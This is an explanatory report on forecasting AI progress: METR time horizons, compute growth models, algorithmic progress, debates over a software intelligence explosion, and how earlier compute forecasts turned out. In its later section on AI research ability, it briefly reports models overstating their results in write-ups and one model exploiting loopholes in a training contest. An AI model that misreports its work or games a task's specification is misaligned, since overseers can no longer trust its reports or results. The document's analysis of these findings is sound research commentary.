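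Ord's main example is GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the training compute of GPT-4 but disappointed OpenAI, which soon withdrew it. A larger model also costs more to run, so customers may not want to pay for a modest gain in quality. Ord's growth rate covers only pretraining, while Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year covers whole training runs, so his can be lower without contradicting Epoch's.

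Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and the law for predicting text does not apply to it. To judge how compute affects finished models, forecasters need a measure of what those models can do.

### Measuring capability in human time

The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve relating success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a trend METR (2026) describes as smooth.

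The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually work much faster. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of four-hour tasks, so nobody could safely delegate all of them to it. METR warns that the error in a single model's horizon has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks.

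The long-run growth rate is more reliable than any single measurement. The data cover tasks from a few seconds to many hours long, so a twofold error in one model's time horizon would hardly change that rate.

### A model that links time horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose a model of how time horizon depends on compute. They start by assuming that the horizon, *Y*, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute, *C*, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, *A*:

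*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

They then assume that algorithms improve because developers run experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when developers run more experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, algorithmic progress would therefore slow down. To keep it steady, experimental compute has to keep growing, and in the long run

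growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Suppose also that *F* is a power law with exponent γ, and that experiments and final training runs take constant shares of research compute. Then

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

The growth rates in these equations are logarithmic, so they are proportional to the number of doublings per year. If research compute starts to double half as often, so does the time horizon.

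Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. With unchanged algorithms, ten times as much training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times as much compute. More research compute also allows more experiments that improve the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95, so this second effect is almost as large as the first. Together, the two effects make the horizon double nearly as often as research compute does (0.45 × 1.95 ≈ 0.9). This is consistent with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at almost the same rate.

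The weakest assumption is that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. The number of researchers and the money spent on AI also grew roughly exponentially over those years, so either could explain steady growth in time horizon about as well as compute does. Whitfill and colleagues also test a version in which human researchers matter. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. But they assume that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute.

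### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *F* is a power law, models that differ only in training compute should lie on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

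The regression used one slope for all 30 data points, which spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 91% of the variation that the starting levels did not (R² = 0.906).

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with little data for its size. The authors corrected for this with a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, which predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training text. For each model, they calculated the least compute that could have reached the same loss. Using that instead of the actual compute raised the R² to 0.949.

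This is good evidence that the relationship is roughly a power law, but it is weaker than 30 independent points would be, because the same few models appear once per benchmark and come from only two families. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Some flattening also remains, since a curve that allows for diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

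### The forecast of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues turned the model into a forecast using OpenAI's internal projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its previous pace until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

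If the seven-month trend continued, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. For an 80% success rate on these tasks, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after compute growth slows. If the horizon starts doubling every 14 months instead of every seven, a milestone three doublings past the slowdown comes 21 months late, and one six doublings past it comes 42 months late. A milestone that models reach before 2028 isn't delayed.

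Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. With the more flexible curve, AI reaches 50% success on week-long tasks seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast. The result is therefore sensitive to a slight curve in a trend fitted to two model families.

### What METR measured in 2026

A year later, the time horizon is growing much faster than in the data behind the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a doubling time of seven months. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers can be checked. Going by those two figures alone, the horizon doubled 4.8 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2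 months.

Comparisons over shorter periods are much less reliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Taken literally, these figures mean the horizon was doubling every two months. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been small or very large.

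The speed-up began well before 2026. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024. Growth in Epoch's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Did compute growth speed up too?

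According to the model, the horizon can double almost twice as often only if research compute does too. For that, research compute would have to grow about tenfold a year if the two double at the same rate, as they did at OpenAI up to 2025, or almost 14-fold with the separately estimated exponents.

Worldwide additions have not followed that pattern. They have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But the model is about research compute at the leading developers, which have been increasing their share of the chips. The next table shows how often the horizon would double at different growth rates of research compute, again assuming that both double equally often.

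| Growth of research compute per year | Where compute has grown at that rate | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Worldwide chip sales since 2024 | 9 months |
| 3.3 times | Rate that matches METR's original trend | 7 months |
| 4.2 times | Five leading US developers in 2025, all uses | 6 months |
| 5.7 times | Anthropic in 2025, all uses | 5 months |
| 10 times | No known developer | 3.6 months |

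The developers' figures include the chips that serve users, and nobody has published a series for research compute alone, but spending gives a rough idea. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew about 1.6-fold in 2025. If a dollar bought 30% to 49% more computing power, its research compute grew only 2.1- to 2.4-fold.

Anthropic's research spending grew much faster, by about 4.1 times a year between 2025 and the first half of 2026, or 5.3 to 6.1 times a year in computing power. These rates are probably too high because the 2026 figure includes internal use of Claude.

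Research compute therefore explains, at best, a doubling time of a little under five months at the fastest-growing developer. The delay between buying chips and releasing a model doesn't explain the rest, since even in 2024 the world's stock of chips grew only about fourfold. Something other than the quantity of compute must account for much of the acceleration, unless the measurements exaggerate it.

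### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute, so developers could increase it enormously without much effect on the total. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and raises reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 100. Reinforcement learning compute grows 100-fold, but total training compute only roughly doubles, from 101 units to 200.

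This kind of growth can't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up half of a run's compute, it can't grow much faster than the run itself. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted early in 2026 that the horizon, then growing about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's trend showed no slowdown by November, though a trend fitted over a long period would barely show a recent one. In Grok 4, released in July 2025, reinforcement learning already used almost as much compute as pretraining. The growing share of reinforcement learning is therefore a good explanation for the first year of the acceleration but a weaker one for the second.

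Models also use more compute per task than they used to. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent can test its work and try again. Ord gives the example of a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which used a great deal of compute on puzzles that a person would solve for under $5. Whitfill and colleagues' model has no term for inference, so any gain from this extra compute would appear in it as better algorithms.

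Cost limits this source of growth, since at some point hiring a person is cheaper. That limit seems to be some way off. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived together, and developers use the first to teach the second, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Both work best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

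### AI help with research

If AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, capability can grow faster than compute. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research caused about 80% of the speed-up.

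METR's finding is about training compute, so it doesn't rule out that faster growth in experimental compute played a part. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it did. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas, and accounting for that increase brings the share of the acceleration due to AI below 50%. Both figures are uncertain, because Tadepalli's comes from a formula for how labor and compute combine, and METR's is a judgment based on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted.

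A single large model may also account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived. On that graph, scores rose 1.63 times as fast after Mythos as before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests the jump could reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't repeat.

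AI help can't explain the start of the acceleration, because models with horizons of well under an hour were of limited use to researchers in 2024. It is a more plausible cause of the growth since late 2025.

### New tasks and real work

METR also added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, because the best models could already do most of the old ones. METR says the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

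If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, the best model's time horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, and the doubling time since March 2025 is 5.3 months instead of 4.2. METR's estimates for those tasks would have to be four times too high to explain the whole acceleration and bring the doubling time back to about seven months.

Data on real work provide a separate check. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months.

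On the same curves, however, the 80% horizon, which measures reliable work, hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. These estimates are a long extrapolation from two data points a month, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses more of OpenAI's data, corrects for ambiguous tasks, and also arrives at about 16 minutes. Naam's estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Benchmark scores would have implied an 80% horizon 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

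Models lag further behind on tasks that need judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The acceleration on checkable tasks therefore looks real, although a doubling time of 3.6 months probably overstates how fast models are improving at ordinary research work. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the most likely causes of the first phase of the acceleration. AI help and more experimental compute probably account for much of the rest, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much each contributed.

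### What a compute slowdown would do now

At the recent pace, public models would reach month-long tasks before the 2028 slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast in 2025, so the slowdown would not delay this milestone. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, public models would reach 167 hours at 50% success in about nine months, around the late summer of 2027.

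In METR's series, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about four hours with 80% success in early 2026. If that horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month around the end of 2027. OpenAI's data on real tasks give reason to doubt that it will grow that fast, so a slowdown in 2028 could still delay reliable month-long work by years.

An earlier slowdown would have a larger effect. If developers' budgets stopped growing now and only chips improved, research compute would grow about 1.4 times a year. The model's horizon would then double every 25 months and take more than five years to grow from 27 hours to a month. If worldwide chip sales stayed at their late-2026 level and developers kept a constant share of the chips, research compute would grow fivefold by September 2031. The horizon would reach only about 135 hours, although 80% of the world's chips would be new.

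These figures are probably too pessimistic, since the model has already underestimated progress once. The other sources of growth wouldn't stop if compute grew more slowly, but they would slow down, because they depend on compute too. Reinforcement learning needs chips to produce and score an AI model's attempts, longer reasoning uses more inference, and the agents that help with research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. How much these sources would slow depends on how far better methods can make up for missing hardware.

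## How far could AI improve without new hardware?

If factories stopped making AI chips today, developers could still look for better ways to train and run models on the chips they have. Better training methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Five more years at that pace would have the same effect as a 243-fold increase in training compute, while a chip stock growing 2.5-fold a year would provide a 98-fold increase over the same period. But the pace might not last without new chips, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

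### How fast training methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need for the same result. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 200 published results on predicting text, from 2012 to 2023, to separate the effect of the year from the effects of model size and training data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

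If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. The interval for that yearly factor runs from 1.8 to 5.3, so after five years of compounding, the total saving could be anything from 20-fold to 4,000-fold.

These estimates also leave out some of the improvements developers have made. They are based on how accurately models predict text, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points out that this measure doesn't capture gains from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. The threefold figure could therefore be too low for finished models.

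### Gains that appear only at large scale

A freeze on new chips might slow algorithmic progress for another reason. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving that the earlier estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. When they tested the main ones in small models, these accounted for less than a tenfold saving in total. Published results suggest that inventions they didn't test added less than another tenfold.

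Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older design, the LSTM, grows with the amount of training compute. With this included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a saving in training compute of about 6,900-fold.

Suppose a new method saves half the compute on a small training run and nine-tenths on a run a million times as large. A developer that trains larger models every year would record growing savings from this method, even if nobody invented another. Some of the progress credited to better methods therefore comes from having more chips. If training runs stopped growing, developers would keep the savings they have at today's scale, but those savings would no longer increase without new methods.

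### More output from the chips that exist

Running models efficiently is a separate problem from training them efficiently. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Epoch AI index described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). All of that growth came from new hardware rather than efficiency gains, even though peak speed grew only 2.6-fold. The index rates only the hardware, so a chip sold in 2024 has the same score in both years.

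The index assumes an agent that has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. For this work, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do as much as eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times that of one H200. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, accounted for 73% of the world's capacity to run agents in mid-2026 but 50% of the world's total peak speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

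Capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, so 78% of it was less than a year old. Without those chips, developers could have run far fewer agents, so counting H100 equivalents understates how much unbuilt hardware matters for running agents. The next gain should be smaller, since Epoch expects Nvidia's coming Rubin system to handle about 2.2 times as much of this work per chip as the GB300.

Developers could get some more training out of existing chips. When Epoch tested GB300s with the model Kimi K3, the chips produced about half the output that the index predicted. If the prediction is right, better software could roughly double that output. Raising utilization during reinforcement learning from 10% to 30% would triple the amount of this training that the same chips could do. Developers could also give the final training run more than the roughly 10% of research compute it usually gets. But each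 of these gains is limited, and a developer can make it only once.

The price of running AI has fallen much faster than chips have improved. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that no earlier transformative technology became cheaper so quickly. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so even the slowest of these declines includes a roughly sixfold gain that better hardware doesn't explain. Much of that gain probably comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, though some may come from lower profit margins. Each year, a fixed stock of chips could therefore run many more copies of a model as good as today's, which would matter a great deal if those copies could do AI research.

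### Can research labor replace experiments?

A software-driven acceleration, often called a software intelligence explosion, would begin when AI systems took over improving AI methods. Better methods would produce better AI researchers, who would improve the methods faster still, with no increase in hardware. The main objection is that researchers can't tell which ideas work without testing them, and the tests need chips. If a developer added more AI researchers, they would all have to wait for the same chips.

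Tom Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula that economists use for factories:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace at which methods improve, *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labor, and *α* is the weight of compute, which Davidson sets at one-half. The dispute is mostly about *ρ*, which measures how far labor can substitute for compute. If *ρ* is negative, compute limits the pace no matter how much labor is added, and if *ρ* is zero, there is no such limit. The next table shows how much faster methods would improve if labor increased and compute stayed the same.

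| *ρ* | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Davidson was responding to an essay by Epoch AI that used a *ρ* of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch concluded that a software-driven acceleration would run out before methods became ten times more efficient, although it said nobody had a good estimate of *ρ* for AI research. Davidson thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

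With ten times the labor, Epoch's value and Davidson's range give nearly the same result, 2.4 compared with 2.8 to 3.2. The results differ much only when labor has grown a hundredfold or more, so a modest speed-up at an AI company today is very weak evidence about which estimate is right.

Even Epoch's ceiling would allow very fast progress for a while. If better methods now cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, progress six times as fast would cut it by a factor of several hundred each year. That pace probably wouldn't last with a fixed number of chips, because improvements get harder to find.

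### Davidson's reasons for optimism about labor

Davidson first objects that economists have estimated *ρ* from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software-driven acceleration would change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also come out closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganize production to use whatever has become plentiful. These points are a good reason to distrust −0.4 but a weaker reason to prefer a number nearer zero, because AI research could just as easily be more dependent on its equipment than a factory is.

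He also argues that the factory data cover the effect of adding workers, not of having smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, and their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but his point seems right, since better researchers waste fewer experiments.

Davidson argues that when methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This would not help if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs were informative, because those would still need as much computing power. But the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments near that size that anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If they were essential, Davidson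 says, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it hasn't.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because developers also hired many more researchers over that decade, which could have hidden a growing shortage of large experiments. The work by Gundlach and colleagues also gives the skeptic some support, since a method that helps mainly at large scale may look useless in a small test. On the other hand, they detected the transformer's growing advantage by training small models of several sizes and extrapolating, the kind of shortcut Davidson has in mind.

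Finally, Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would hit a ceiling below a tenfold speedup in progress, because they could try so many things: smaller experiments, better data, stopping bad runs early, or better software around the model. It would be enough for one of these to work without much compute. He admits that a skeptic could simply accept such a low ceiling. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that methods could improve enough within a year, without new hardware, to match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute.

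In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam is more skeptical. The loop can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. Naam calculates that this would require a loop 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest. Davidson thinks the returns to research are comfortably large enough if compute doesn't limit progress, so the two also disagree about how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

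### Measuring the trade-off inside AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate directly how well labor can substitute for compute, using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor substituted for compute very well. When they assumed instead that useful experiments must be close to the growing size of the best models, labor and compute became complements, so extra labor alone would achieve little. The result depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are good enough, which their data can't determine.

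OpenAI has published some indirect evidence from a November 2026 survey, which asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These answers suggest that losing 30% of a team's compute would hurt about as much as losing 40% of its people.

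In Davidson's formula, that means a compute weight of about 0.59. With *ρ* at −0.2, this small change in the weight would lower the ceiling from 32 to about 14. That is a reason to treat Davidson's ceilings as rough, but the trades were hypothetical, so they don't establish the true ceiling.

OpenAI also seems to have too few chips for all the work its researchers want to do. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the compute allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved work on other models onto the hardware, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research and says it may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but agents can't account for all of the increase because the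 company also had much more compute than in 2025.

### What AI researchers can do so far

To make up for a shortage of chips, AI systems would have to come up with good research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew about it.

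In a related test, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute and model use to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed and rejected both attempts. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When the agents' own automatic reviews found problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

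Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of compute can't explain that failure. More chips for experiments probably wouldn't have fixed it either. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the diagnosis is consistent with Epoch's result.

Models do better when someone else has defined the goal. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single A100 chip. Fable set the record and also led at exploiting loopholes in the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did poorly in Epoch's test, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model by itself. Applying known methods to a new model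 seems to take less judgment than inventing a method.

The success rates that OpenAI reported in November show the same unevenness, since they depended heavily on the type of work:

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

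The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the doubling in agents' success on two- to four-hour tasks since March may partly reflect better choices of task, because researchers changed what they delegated over the year. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, though agents contributed important ones to the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage.

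These results affect how to count labor in Davidson's formula. By October, agents at OpenAI were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. But if the agents lack judgment, research labor has grown by much less than that. For now, the quality of AI agents as researchers seems to limit a software-driven acceleration at least as much as the supply of chips does.

### Is research already speeding up?

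AI agents can speed up research without coming up with the main ideas, by shortening the time between having an idea and testing it. The best evidence that this is happening is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied data on unreleased models.

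The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated much higher gains, saying they worked up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these polls little weight, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

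The change looks smaller in OpenAI's figures. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch measured for the whole industry from late 2024. But reasoning models had already sped up progress before Epoch's period began, so the comparison probably understates how much has changed.

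If METR's central estimate is right, unbuilt compute matters less than it used to. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration, training compute grew fivefold a year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year. Growth in compute would then have accounted for about 59% of progress. For capability to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute grew at the same rate, methods would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as before, and compute's share of progress would fall to 31%. With the estimate of 1.4, methods would have to improve about twice as fast as before.

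On the higher estimate, capability would keep rising faster than it did before October 2025 even if training compute stopped growing, provided that methods kept improving at the new pace. That is a big assumption, because Anthropic's experimental compute was growing too. If Tadepalli is right that this growth explains much of the acceleration, a compute freeze would remove part of the gain.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that no shortage of data, experimental compute or training compute looked likely to stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The finding also describes a company whose spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so it can't show what would happen to one that received no new chips.

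The boldest conclusion from such evidence is the AI Futures Project's forecast, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the stock at the end of 2027 will be only about 6% of the stock at the end of 2030. On this forecast, the most important step in automating AI research would therefore need very few of the chips still to be built by the end of 2030. The rest would determine how many AI systems could do research at once and how many of their ideas they could test.

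## How have earlier compute forecasts turned out?

The deadlines for several forecasts of AI compute growth have now passed. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in *AI and Compute* that rising costs would soon slow the growth of the largest training runs. A forecast from April 2024 gave a 33% chance of a sharp slowdown right after GPT-5. Two months later, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years.

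AI 2027 forecast the world's stock of chips in April 2025. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extrapolated the trend in capital spending. The table compares these two forecasts and another by Epoch AI with what has happened since. The forecasts cover different quantities, so a forecaster can be right about the world's stock of chips and wrong about the largest training run.

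| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Largest training run | Compute stops doubling every 3.4 months well before 2026 | Right: it has doubled about every 5 months since 2020 |
| Slowdown after GPT-5 | April 2024 | GPUs used in the largest runs | 33% chance of much slower growth | Unclear: developers rarely disclose their runs |
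| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Largest cluster | 100,000 H100e in 2024 | Right |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Largest cluster | 1 million H100e and 1 GW in 2026 | Right: the largest site has 1.48 million and 1.2 GW |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Largest cluster | 10 million H100e and 10 GW in 2028 | Not yet due, and behind |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | World AI investment | About $500 billion in 2026 | Too low: close to $1 trillion |
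| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | One big technology company's AI revenue | $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Probably too early: Anthropic was at $47 billion in May |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | World stock | 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 | Not yet due, and ahead of schedule |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Largest training run | 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 | Probably too high: the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 |
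| Epoch AI | 2025 | Largest AI supercomputer | 9 GW in 2030 | Not yet due, and on course |
| Epoch AI | February 2026 | Hyperscalers' capital spending | $770 billion in 2026 | Almost due, and very close |

### A slowdown that had already happened

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser extended that trend and estimated its cost from the prices Google charged to rent its chips. They projected that by June 2026, training the largest model would cost more than the United States produces in a year. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, that date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

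Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that growth in training compute had to slow. Had the old trend continued, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 5.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,100 times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But the trend had broken before they wrote. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* pointed out that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser themselves noticed that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for 2020.

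Their prediction of what would come next was less accurate. They expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on massive increases in compute. Grok 4 then used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. In a later report, *Summary of Scaling AI*, CSET still thought that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Yet Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Growth of five times a year is much slower than 11.5 times, but still fast enough to transform the industry.

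Lohn and Musser were much better on the near future. They guessed that training GPT-4 would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the later estimate. They did badly on the supply of chips, inferring from Nvidia's revenue that 28 million of its GPUs went to data centers each year. Epoch AI counts fewer than 800,000 Nvidia AI chips sold between February and December 2022. Lohn and Musser had warned that their figure was probably far too high, and the error made little difference to their argument, because when compute doubles every 3.4 months, a tenfold error in the supply of chips moves the breaking point by only 11 months.

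### Could anyone build a gigawatt data center in time?

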